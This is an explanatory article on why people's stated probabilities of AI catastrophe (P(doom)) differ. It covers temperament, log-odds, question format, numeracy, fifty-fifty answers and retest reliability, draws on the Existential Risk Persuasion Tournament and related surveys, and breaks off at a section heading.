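# Temperament and stated probabilities of AI catastrophe

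## What can go into a stated probability of catastrophe

P(doom) is an informal name for a person's stated probability that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. AI researchers used the term among themselves for years, and in 2026 it spread to legislators, investors and newspaper columnists. Estimates differ by orders of magnitude, presumably in part because people know different things and reason differently about them. Temperament may also contribute. Given the same evidence, someone who worries easily or generally expects things to turn out badly might give a higher figure, and someone unusually calm might give a lower one.

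### Figures in public use in 2026

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He was backing a resignation post by his colleague Jacob Coxon, which had drawn over 110 million views according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The table lists his figure with others from that article, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), and a list in Shendruk (2026), *Stop trusting the extinction math*. Nate Soares's figure comes from Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*. Some of the speakers first gave their figures before 2026.

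| Speaker | Stated probability | Outcome and deadline, where reported |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "doom", no deadline |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | above 95% | extinction, no deadline |
| Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety | above 80% | extinction, no deadline |
| Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | above 50% | extinction within ten years |
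| Elon Musk | around 20% | "doom", no deadline |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome, no deadline |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | extinction |
| Evan Hubinger | above 10% | extinction within ten years |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | above 0% | extinction, no deadline |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | no number; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "doom", no deadline |

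People who state a probability of catastrophe are answering different questions. Axios notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* similarly warns about differences in deadlines and conditions. A single figure can also hide an assumption about how governments will respond. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* objects to P(doom) because someone who thinks the world cannot prevent a catastrophe and someone who thinks it can but won't will both report the same high number.

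Definitions do not explain the whole spread, though. Soares and Hubinger both give estimates for extinction within ten years, but Soares's lower bound is 50% and Hubinger's is 10%. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, cites a project whose AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Extinction would include those billion deaths, so a consistent forecaster could not give it a higher probability by the same date.

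Shendruk calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" because nobody has measured or calculated anything. Hinton similarly calls his own estimate a gut feeling. If they are right, much of the spread in estimates must come from something other than data, and temperament is an obvious candidate. But Shendruk's objection applies equally to a figure near zero, which has no better statistics behind it. It also seems to us to prove less than Shendruk wants, because people can reason well or badly about an unprecedented event without having a frequency to consult.

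A stated probability may also differ from what the speaker believes. Harford points out that people make predictions to attract attention or build a reputation, as well as to inform decisions. A speaker's conduct is some evidence of whether they are sincere. Soares told an interviewer that he has put nothing into his retirement account for a decade, which suggests that he means what he says but doesn't show how he came to believe it.

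### Anxiety, neuroticism and pessimism

Psychologists distinguish trait anxiety, a lasting tendency to feel tense and to worry across many kinds of situation, from state anxiety, the feeling at a given moment. Rossi, Xenidou-Dervou and Cipora (2023), in *Emotions and mathematics*, follow the traditional view that trait anxiety is one part of neuroticism, a broader proneness to frequent and intense negative emotions, along with a sense of not being able to cope. Dispositional pessimism is a general expectation that things will turn out badly. People can have this expectation without feeling tense, and anxious people may worry a great deal about outcomes they think unlikely.

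Researchers measure all of these by having people rate short statements about themselves. The wording varies between questionnaires, but typical items run roughly as follows:

- Trait anxiety: how often, in general, the person worries about things that don't really matter, or feels nervous and restless.
- State anxiety: how tense or how calm the person feels right now.
- Neuroticism: whether the person gets upset easily, or has frequent changes of mood.
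- Dispositional pessimism: whether the person rarely expects things to go well for them, or thinks that whatever can go wrong for them will.

Items like these concern the respondent's own life, so someone can score as an optimist and still expect civilisation to end badly. A high P(doom) is therefore not in itself a sign of dispositional pessimism.

Worry about AI does not establish trait anxiety either. Rossi and colleagues sorted 328 British university students by their levels of general, test and mathematics anxiety and found five profiles. Some students were high on all three, but others were anxious mainly about mathematics or mainly about tests. Worry about technology could be just as specific. For example, the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that until recently his "anxiety of choice" was climate change.

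### Log-odds and the five components

To ask how much temperament adds to a figure, one needs a scale on which adding makes sense. Percentages serve badly. Going from 0.01% to 1% is a hundredfold increase and going from 20% to 25% is a modest one, yet the second step is the larger in percentage points. Statisticians often use log-odds instead, the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

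A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of 1/99, or about −4.60. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4 and log-odds of about −1.39. Even odds give log-odds of 0. Adding a constant to the log-odds multiplies the odds. Adding 0.69, for example, doubles them, which raises a probability of 1% to about 2%, 20% to 33%, or 50% to 67%. An answer of exactly 0% or 100% has no log-odds.

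With that in place, one can write a reported figure as a sum:

**reported log-odds = judgment of the evidence + disposition + worldview + response habits + noise**

The judgment of the evidence is the probability the person would give based on facts and arguments alone. Disposition is the effect of temperament, which can raise or lower that number. Worldview covers preferences about how society should be organised, which may make some dangers easier to believe in than others. Response habits are ways of turning a belief into a number, including the effects of question format and the use of round figures. Axios gives the example of "10%", which can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI laboratory. Noise is whatever would change if the same person answered again next week with no new information, including the effect of passing anxiety.

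Two people might each put the probability of catastrophe at 5% based on the evidence alone. If disposition doubles the odds for one and halves them for the other, they will report about 9.5% and 2.6%. A listener would think they disagree substantially about AI, even though they agree exactly on the evidence.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, favour a similar model, which divides the drivers of good judgment into bias, information and noise. The sum here splits bias into disposition, worldview and response habits, because these have to be measured differently.

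Treating the components as separate is a simplification, because they can affect one another. Gowers admits that part of him had actively resisted thinking about AI extinction, because he feared the moral responsibilities that a high estimate would bring. A motive like that changes which arguments a person reads, and so affects how they judge the evidence, rather than adding a fixed amount to their log-odds. Gowers's fear inclined him not to take the risk seriously, while a worrier who reads every alarming report would have the opposite problem.

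Measuring disposition also requires a zero point, usually the average person in some comparison group. This choice is a convention and does not mean that an average temperament is the accurate one.

### What it means for a trait to explain a difference

Studies of temperament usually report how much of the variance in people's answers a trait explains. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. If trait anxiety and reported log-odds correlate at 0.3, anxiety explains 9% of the variance (0.3 squared), which means that knowing everyone's anxiety score would reduce the squared error in guessing their answers by 9%. The correlation alone doesn't show that anxiety influenced the answers.

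The 9% share describes differences within a group, not how much of one person's P(doom) comes from anxiety. It can also make the effect look smaller than it is. Suppose that log-odds in the group have a standard deviation of 2, which is wide but not absurd. With a correlation of 0.3, a person one standard deviation above average in anxiety would be expected to have log-odds 0.6 higher than average. This multiplies the odds by about 1.8 and raises a probability of 5% to nearly 9%.

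The share of variance that a trait explains does not show whether the group's average is too high or too low. Adding 1 to every member's log-odds raises each figure (5% becomes 12.5%) but does not change the spread in log-odds, the correlation with the trait, or the share of variance explained. If all members were equally anxious, anxiety would explain none of the variance even if it had inflated every answer. Anxiety could also explain a third of the variance in a group whose average was exactly right, with anxious members too high and calm members too low. A finding that anxious people give higher figures therefore does not show whether the anxious or the calm are mistaken.

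### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) provides the most detailed figures for studying these differences. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts) and 80 were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk generally.

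*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants were given 59 questions and typically spent dozens of hours on them. They first forecast alone, then debated in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then joined mixed teams before forecasting again. The organisers defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000. The medians for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and those for AI come from Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute.

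| Median forecast | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |

The experts in the AI rows are the 30 or so AI specialists. Their odds for extinction by 2100 are about eight times the superforecasters', a gap of 2.1 in log-odds. For 2030, the gap in percentage points is almost zero, but the odds differ by a factor of 200.

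Some of this disagreement was about when advanced AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can fully substitute for human labour, would arrive by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and that of the 20-odd AI experts rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' odds fell from about nine times the superforecasters' to about six times, so agreeing on a date would have closed only a small part of the gap. With so few experts, the exact ratios deserve little weight.

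Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They also found that the strongest proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones. They suggest that people look for confirming evidence more freely when an embarrassing score is further off, which would leave more room for disposition and worldview to affect long-range forecasts. However, the same pattern would appear if the two camps sincerely disagreed about a danger that both expect to be small for some years, so we do not think the result is strong evidence about motives.

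### A question that nobody will score

When questions resolve quickly, a forecaster's record shows any tendency to guess too high or too low. If a forecaster says 20% on several hundred occasions and the event follows on 10% of them, those forecasts are about 0.8 too high in log-odds. Anyone can subtract the excess without knowing whether it came from anxiety or from a habit of rounding up.

If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If humanity survives to 2100, that will hardly show which of the two XPT groups forecast better, since the median probability of surviving the AI threat was 97% among the AI experts and 99.6% among the superforecasters. Survival is strong evidence only against high probabilities of catastrophe with near deadlines, such as Soares's. It can never show that a very low probability was too low, so an error caused by an unusually calm temperament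 is harder to detect than one caused by an anxious temperament.

For questions beyond 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other forecasters will say. People who did well at it gave lower figures. In the top fifth, the median probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts, though that group of experts had only five people. Hadshar warns that superforecasters scored better by predicting one another, which may only mean that they know one another well. Reciprocal scoring can penalise a person whose temperament differs from the group's, but it cannot detect a bias that the whole group shares, because the best prediction of the others' answers will include that bias.

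The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated progress in AI, a shared error that comparing the two groups in 2022 could not have revealed. The project that Harford describes tries to address this by also forecasting smaller AI disasters, down to a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses, because people can observe these and score the forecasts. It is unknown how far accuracy on these forecasts carries over to forecasts of extinction.

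A single stated P(doom) is one observed number that depends on five unknown terms. Separating those terms requires other measurements of the same person, starting with whether they give the same answer when the question is worded differently.

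## Check the number: numeracy, fifty-fifty answers and question format

A person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% may be frightened, or may be using 15% to mean "unlikely". Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, told a New York Times podcast that she had to be an optimist about human extinction. When the interviewer asked whether that meant zero, she said no, maybe 15%. Ezra Karger, a research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, recounts the exchange in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* as an example of how very smart people can misjudge low probabilities. Khan's figure falls within the ranges that Amodei and Hinton give, but reading it as a sign of anxiety would contradict her stated optimism.

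Someone who answers in whole percentages can't give a number between 0% and 1%. If they believe the chance of an event is 1 in 10,000 and don't want to call it impossible, they will say 1%, which is a hundred times what they believe. Their answer could also be too high by fifty percentage points, but it can't be too low by more than a hundredth of a point. Careless answers about a rare event therefore raise a survey's average, even if none of the respondents is afraid.

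### Percentages against "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a public survey alongside the XPT, with 912 college graduates recruited through the online platform Prolific. When the researchers asked for percentages, the graduates' median forecasts for extinction by 2100 fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, both for AI and for all causes together. Karger first wondered whether the tournament had taught him anything he could not have learned by asking random people on the internet.

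The researchers then surveyed the same group again, this time giving them ten examples of events with known probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents now had to fill in the X in "a 1 in X chance".

| Median for extinction by 2100 | Answer in percent | Answer as "1 in X", after examples | Fall in log-odds |
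|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 13.6 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 13.3 |

The second method gave a median for AI 600,000 times lower than the first. By comparison, the gap between the XPT's AI experts and its superforecasters on the same question was 2.1 in log-odds, and the effect in the earlier illustration, which assumed a correlation of 0.3 with anxiety, was 0.6. Changing how researchers ask the question can therefore shift answers far more than any plausible effect of temperament, so a comparison between two surveys that used different formats is almost no evidence of which group is more fearful.

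It is unclear which of the two answers was closer to what the graduates believed. By the second method, at least half rated human extinction this century as less likely than a random newborn becoming president. Yet Williams, who wrote up other results from the survey with the institute, reports that the graduates' median year for extinction was 2500. If the risk were the same every year, even odds of extinction by 2500 would imply a chance of about 11% by 2100, which is much closer to 5% than to 1 in 15 million.

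The dates do not deserve much trust either. The graduates' median estimate of the number of people still to be born was 9 billion, a total the world would reach in about 70 years at the present rate of roughly 130 million births a year. Williams cites population modelling that projects at least 10 billion births before 2200, even if fertility fell to about half its current level. Some respondents may have imagined an extinction scenario and written down a year for it without thinking about probabilities.

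### The wording or the examples

The researchers had changed two things at once, and people have disagreed ever since about which of them caused the drop.

One explanation is the "1 in X" wording. People usually see such odds used for lotteries and lightning strikes, and percentages used in election and weather forecasts. To many people, a 0.1% chance of extinction feels low and a 1 in 1,000 chance feels high, although the two are equal. Someone who means "possible, but extremely unlikely" might therefore write 1% when asked for a percentage and 1 in a million when asked for odds.

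The rival explanation is anchoring, people's tendency to give estimates close to a number they have just seen. The examples of lightning deaths and future presidents had just shown respondents several very small numbers. Karger describes a partial test in which his team repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, and several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. The wording had not changed, so this is evidence that the examples influenced the answers. But Karger adds that these respondents may have deliberately chosen that number to say that the risk is as low as anything on the list.

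Some further evidence suggests that the wording alone is not to blame. The graduates' median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.001% in the percentage format, so they could write very small percentages. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) reviews experiments with weather forecasts in which the choice between frequencies and probabilities mattered much less than whether the presentation suited the decision people had to make. One experiment found that people understood probabilities better than frequencies. The weather experiments are only weak evidence, since participants were reading forecasts, not producing them, and weather forecasts seldom involve chances as small as one in a million.

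The "1 in X" format can also be misread. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that readers comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 sometimes take the larger denominator to mean the larger risk. Respondents who made this mistake would enter a larger X the more worried they were, and so state a lower probability. If enough of them did this, more anxious people would appear to consider catastrophe less likely.

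The examples probably explain most of the drop, but a proper test would vary the examples and the wording separately. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events (0.0003% for death by lightning, say), and another would answer "1 in X" after seeing only common ones, such as a die landing on five or a lifetime risk of about 1 in 100 of dying in a car accident. A drop in the first group would point to the examples as the cause, and a drop in the second would point to the wording.

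Even if the examples did cause the drop, they may have helped people more than they misled them. During the interview, Karger asked his host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that a given American will die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, which was closer to the answer Karger gave, around 1 in 50,000. Her improvement can be checked because there are good statistics on stings, but nobody can check in the same way whether a comparison with lightning improves an estimate of extinction.

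### Whether experts would show the same drop

At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried the second method on experts or superforecasters. The effect may be smaller in these groups. Many experts had settled views before the tournament, so the wording would have less influence on their answers. Superforecasters work with probabilities constantly and are willing to write "one in a million" as a percentage, as their median of 0.0001% for AI extinction by 2030 shows.

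The way a question is presented can still influence experts. The XPT's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%, so its participants had anchors too. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes specialists in cancer of the oesophagus who marked their probabilities on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. They were uncomfortable with having so little to guide them. When they had to mark several probabilities on the same line, they seemed to space the marks to look neat.

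Other surveys of AI researchers have had formats that discourage small numbers. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked researchers to divide 100% among possible outcomes of advanced AI. A researcher who thought the worst outcome had a one-in-a-million chance would have had to enter 0.0001% and make the other outcomes add up to 99.9999%, and would probably have been tempted to round.

Even a much weaker effect among experts would matter. If the second method lowered the AI experts' log-odds by a third as much as it lowered the graduates', the experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 would fall from 3% to about 0.04%.

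Researchers can test which ways of asking work for rare events with known answers. Karger describes a large experiment on low and middling probabilities, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov. In early data from a few hundred people, some methods produced more accurate low-probability forecasts than others, but Karger did not know whether the result would hold up and did not yet recommend any method. According to Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute has also considered using simulated worlds in which the true probabilities are known. Success in such tests would justify using a method for questions about AI, although AI extinction, unlike causes of death, has no base rate.

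### Numeracy and overstated rare risks

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities and ratios. Many people have trouble expressing small probabilities as percentages. In a 1997 study of mammography by Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and colleagues, only about one in five of the American women tested could convert 1 in 1,000 into a percentage. Someone who can't do this may still have a sensible idea of how unlikely an event is, but the percentage they give will not convey it.

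People also greatly overstate rare medical risks. William Black and colleagues found in 1995 that American women in their forties overestimated their chance of dying from breast cancer within ten years by a factor of more than twenty. Fear of cancer and its prominence in the news may have contributed, so poor numeracy is not the only possible cause. Karger thinks most people have no feel for chances like 1 in 10,000, because events that rare are not part of everyday life.

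Morris notes that people usually underweight or completely ignore very unlikely events, but overweight them once asked to think about them. Any survey that asks about extinction may therefore inflate the answers. Someone who has never considered extinction from AI and dismisses its probability as zero may be making an equally large mistake in the other direction.

The graduates' other forecasts provide a rough check. In its later accuracy study, the institute found that members of the public with more accurate short-term forecasts tended to give lower estimates of extinction. That would make sense if difficulty with probabilities had inflated some high estimates, but better forecasters may also be better informed or more careful. Among the experts, short-term accuracy had no meaningful relationship with long-term risk estimates, so the result is not grounds for dismissing an expert's high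 figure as innumeracy.

Weak numeracy could also make anxiety look more important than it is. Some of the students Rossi and colleagues studied were anxious mainly about mathematics. People who dread numbers tend to avoid them and get less practice. If they also score higher on general anxiety and overstate rare risks because they handle percentages badly, anxious people will give higher figures in a survey even if fear of AI plays no part. A study of temperament therefore needs a short numeracy test as well as an anxiety questionnaire.

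### Fifty-fifty answers

An answer of 50% is ambiguous, because people often say "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin examined this habit in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999). If people used 50 like any other number, its frequency would fit the pattern of the answers on either side. Often it is far more common than that, even for events that are plainly rare. When American teenagers estimated their chance of dying within a year, their answers were far higher than the real death rate, partly because some of them answered 50%.

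Researchers can estimate how many fifty-fifty answers a survey contains from the height of this spike, but they need a follow-up question to identify who gave them. The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, has asked people who answered 50% whether they thought the event was about as likely as not or were just unsure.

In further work, Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and their colleagues found that children answered 50 more often than adults, and that adults with less education or weaker numeracy did so more often than other adults. Open-ended questions, where respondents write a number in a blank, also produce more fifties than closed scales, such as a line marked from 0 to 100. Presumably a visible scale reminds people that 50 is one number among many, whereas a blank lets them write down the "fifty-fifty" already in their head.

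A closed scale is only a partial solution for questions about extinction, however, because every probability below 1% has to fit into the first hundredth of an ordinary line from 0 to 100. In 2000, Woloshin, Schwartz, Fischhoff and others tested a scale that enlarges this part of the line under a drawing of a magnifying glass, which gives people room to mark a small probability.

A 50% answer about AI catastrophe can mean "I don't know", but some well-informed people sincerely think a catastrophe is about as likely as not, and deleting every 50% answer would remove them from the sample. By contrast, nobody who understands the question believes that a healthy teenager has an even chance of dying this year, so an analyst can safely treat most 50% answers to that question as "I don't know".

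### How fifties can imitate an effect of anxiety

A simple example shows how much damage fifties can do. Suppose that everyone in a survey who holds any belief about AI extinction puts it at 1%, and that everyone else answers 50% to mean "I don't know". If 10% of respondents give fifties, the mean is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%

If 20% give fifties, the mean is 10.8%. The median is 1% in both cases.

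Now suppose half of the respondents are anxious and half are calm, and 20% of the anxious half answer 50%, compared with 10% of the calm half. The anxious group's mean is nearly twice the calm group's, although everyone in both groups believes the probability is 1%. The correlation between anxiety and the answers is about 0.14. In a survey of 400 people, this would pass the usual test of statistical significance, and a researcher could easily publish it as evidence that anxiety raises P(doom). Converting the answers to log-odds would not help, because with only two different answers the correlation is the same on any scale.

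Anxious people might well answer 50% more often, perhaps because anxiety is linked to mathematics anxiety. The example does not establish that they do, but it shows that a researcher has to rule out this possibility before interpreting a difference in means.

The fifties don't move the median here only because everyone with a belief agrees. If their beliefs were instead spread around 1% with a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, the fifties would lie above nearly all the genuine answers and raise the median to about 1.3% if they made up 10% of the sample, or about 1.9% if they made up 20%. That is much closer to 1% than a mean of 10.8%, but the increase still has nothing to do with belief.

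Answers of 0% cause the opposite problem. Some XPT forecasters gave exactly zero, which might mean that they thought extinction impossible or that they had rounded down. Rounding down hardly changes an average of percentages. If a tenth of the people whose estimate is 1% say 0% instead, the mean falls only to 0.9%. But on the log-odds scale, an analyst has to leave a zero out or replace it with a tiny number. Replacing it with 1 in a quadrillion gives log-odds of about −34.5, against −4.6 for an answer of 1%. If calm people round down more often than anxious people, a few such replacements could make calmness look like a strong cause of disbelief.

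### Checks to make before looking at temperament

Someone who can question the person directly should ask for the probability twice, once as a percentage and once as "1 in X", at first without giving examples. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends using several formats to present a risk, and it makes sense to do the same when asking about one. If the person says 10% and later 1 in 1,000, the two answers differ by 4.7 in log-odds, and there is no point in estimating the effect of their temperament until they decide which they mean. In a survey, half the respondents should get the percentage question first, since people may convert their first answer instead of thinking again.

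Small probabilities may be easier to estimate in steps. Stan Pinsent, in a comment on Morris's post, suggests first asking for a rough range, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, then narrowing it. He also suggests telling people what their answers imply. Someone who puts extinction from all biological causes at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8% implies that natural pandemics account for 80% of the biological risk, and may want to revise one of the figures after hearing this. Reference events such as lightning can come last, with the answer recorded before and after.

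Anyone who answers 50% needs a follow-up question about whether they think the event is as likely as not or have no idea, and anyone who answers 0% needs one about whether they mean impossible or just very unlikely. It also helps to ask what outcome they had in mind. A person who pictures the death of 99% of humanity is imagining about 80 million survivors, far more than the XPT's limit of 5,000 survivors.

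A reader who has only a published survey cannot ask these questions, but can look for the exact wording, any examples or earlier estimates that respondents saw, and the median. It is better still to see the full distribution on a logarithmic scale, with answers of 0% and 50% counted separately. Among the XPT's superforecasters, the highest estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero, a spread that their median of 0.38% does not show.

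## Check whether the person would give the same number again

Someone can settle on a format and a definition and still give a different probability a week later. In 2023 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published estimates that included a 22% chance of an AI takeover. He warned that his numbers changed from day to day, and that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. He said this was sometimes because he had considered new evidence, but normally because the numbers expressed his beliefs imprecisely.

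Going from 33% to 66% roughly quadruples the odds, a change of 1.4 in log-odds. In the earlier illustration, being one standard deviation more anxious than average added only 0.6. Christiano's trait anxiety presumably changes little from day to day, so it can't explain why his answers differ, although it could affect the level around which they vary.

### What reliability does to a correlation

Test-retest reliability is the correlation between people's answers to the same question on two occasions. If people don't rely on their first answer when giving the second, and learn nothing relevant in between, it equals the share of the variance in answers that comes from lasting differences between people. A reliability of 0.5 would then mean that half of the variance comes from these differences and half is noise.

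A lasting trait can only explain the lasting half. Errors in measuring the trait weaken the correlation further. Psychologists call this weakening attenuation, and it follows a simple formula:

**observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)**

Here x might be a score on an anxiety questionnaire and y the log-odds of a stated probability. The true r is the correlation between the parts of x and y that would stay the same if the person were asked again. A correlation is the covariance of two measures divided by the product of their standard deviations. Random noise increases the standard deviations and leaves the covariance unchanged, so the correlation shrinks.

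Suppose anxiety has a true correlation of 0.40 with the lasting part of people's stated probabilities, and reliability is 0.8 for the anxiety questionnaire and 0.5 for the stated probabilities. Researchers would observe a correlation of about 0.25, which is 0.40 multiplied by the square root of 0.8 × 0.5. Anxiety would appear to explain 6% of the variance in the answers, though it explains 16% of the variance in their lasting part. Even a perfectly measured trait that completely determined the lasting part would correlate with the answers at only 0.71 and explain 50% of their variance.

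A weak correlation in a survey that asked everyone only once may therefore understate the link. But dividing 0.25 by 0.63 to recover the 0.40 works only if the noise in the two measures is unrelated. Someone having a bad day may score higher on an anxiety questionnaire and also give a higher P(doom) ten minutes later. That would raise the observed correlation even if lasting temperament had no effect. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring the two on different days.

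Reliability also depends on how much a group disagrees. Christiano's three numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.7 in log-odds. If everyone's answers varied that much from day to day, the reliability would be about 0.88 in a group whose answers had a standard deviation of 2, but only about 0.5 in one with a standard deviation of 1. So the question might separate people well in a mixed crowd but badly among colleagues who hold similar views.

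A reader with a single figure can use reliability to estimate a range around it. The standard deviation of the noise is the group's standard deviation times √(1 − reliability). If the group's standard deviation is 2 in log-odds and the reliability is 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4. A person whose usual answer is 5% would then answer between 1.3% and 18% on about two days in three. With a reliability of 0.9, the range would be 2.7% to 9%.

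### Forecasters who were asked more than once

No published study seems to have asked people for their P(doom), waited until they had forgotten their answers, and asked again. The nearest work on reliability concerns ordinary forecasts. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues gave seven surveys to 1,147 people recruited online. Some questions asked for the probability that a quantity, such as the dollar's value in roubles, would fall within each of several ranges. Others fixed the probability and asked for the quantity, such as the value that the dollar had a 25% chance of staying at or below. Participants' accuracy in the first survey correlated with their accuracy in the fifth at 0.26 for probabilities and 0.58 for quantities.

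These correlations can't simply serve as the reliability of P(doom) in the attenuation formula, because accuracy depends on how events turn out as well as on what people say. Someone could give exactly the same probability twice and score well once and badly the next time. The result is still a reason not to treat a few stated probabilities as a precise measurement of the person who gave them.

The lack of movement between the two camps in the XPT is only limited evidence that individual forecasts are stable, because a group's median can stay still while its members move in opposite directions. The tournament also ended before ChatGPT came out, too early to test how people responded to the most striking news. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it, which may have given them less reason to doubt their own.

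*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports figures for individual participants in the next project by the tournament's organisers. In April and May 2023, 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics took part in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online, and summarised one another's views in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. All the participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

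The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. In log-odds, the gap between the medians shrank from 5.8 to 5.3. Six concerned participants lowered their figures and five left them unchanged. Among the sceptics, five raised theirs, four lowered them, one made no change, and one corrected a typing error. The table shows some of the participants who changed their figures.

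| First figure | Last figure | Change in log-odds | Reason the participant gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | −1.25 | Growing public concern had made a slowdown in AI research more likely |
| 22.9% | 17.5% | −0.34 | The record of *Homo sapiens* driving other human species extinct was less bleak than expected |
| 0.4% | 1.1% | +1.02 | A period in which AI is gaining control but is not yet clearly superior could be dangerous |
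| 0.2% | 0.1% | −0.69 | Had been "hedging up", partly from a dislike of forecasting 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | −1.61 | None for the fall; had gone lower still, then doubled the figure because most others were higher |
| 0.000001% | 0.0001% | +4.61 | Expected any future change to be upward; gave no real reason for the last tenfold increase |

The first and last log-odds correlate at about 0.97 across the 21 participants who remain after excluding the typing error. But Rosenberg and colleagues had chosen people who disagreed strongly, which alone guarantees a high correlation. The correlation is 0.94 among the concerned participants. Among the sceptics it is about 0.86, excluding the person in the last row, whose extreme figures dominate the calculation. These correlations probably still overstate how well people would reproduce a number they had forgotten, because the participants were updating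 forecasts they already knew, and leaving a forecast unchanged counted as giving the same answer again.

None of the sceptics changed their figure by more than one percentage point, but in log-odds they moved more than the concerned group. The median change, ignoring direction, multiplied or divided the odds by about 1.7 among the sceptics and by 1.2 among the concerned participants. The groups are too small to establish a general rule, but very low figures need a retest as much as high ones do. The person who went from 0.000001% to 0.0001% admitted arguing endlessly with themselves over the number of zeros. The participant who had been hedging upward had also worked through the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's series of questions, which breaks the danger into steps, and got an answer about a hundredth of the figure they had been reporting.

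The Forecasting Research Institute noticed possible personality differences between the groups. The sceptics spent longer on each question and met deadlines more often, so they may have been more conscientious, and some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experience. These are impressions rather than questionnaire scores, and neither trait is the same as anxiety or pessimism.

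A larger panel has answered a related question twice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) follows 264 experts and superforecasters over about nine months. They forecast how much AI would affect society by 2040 on Nate Silver's scale of technological importance, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Of the participants, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

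Answers that stay within one point are less stable than they sound, because one point on this scale is the difference between electricity and agriculture. The experts' average was only 0.36 points above the superforecasters' when the panel first answered, and many people could have changed places within the group without moving more than one point. The scale also measures the size of AI's effects, good or bad, so stability on it is at best a rough guide to the stability of P(doom).

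### A change within an hour

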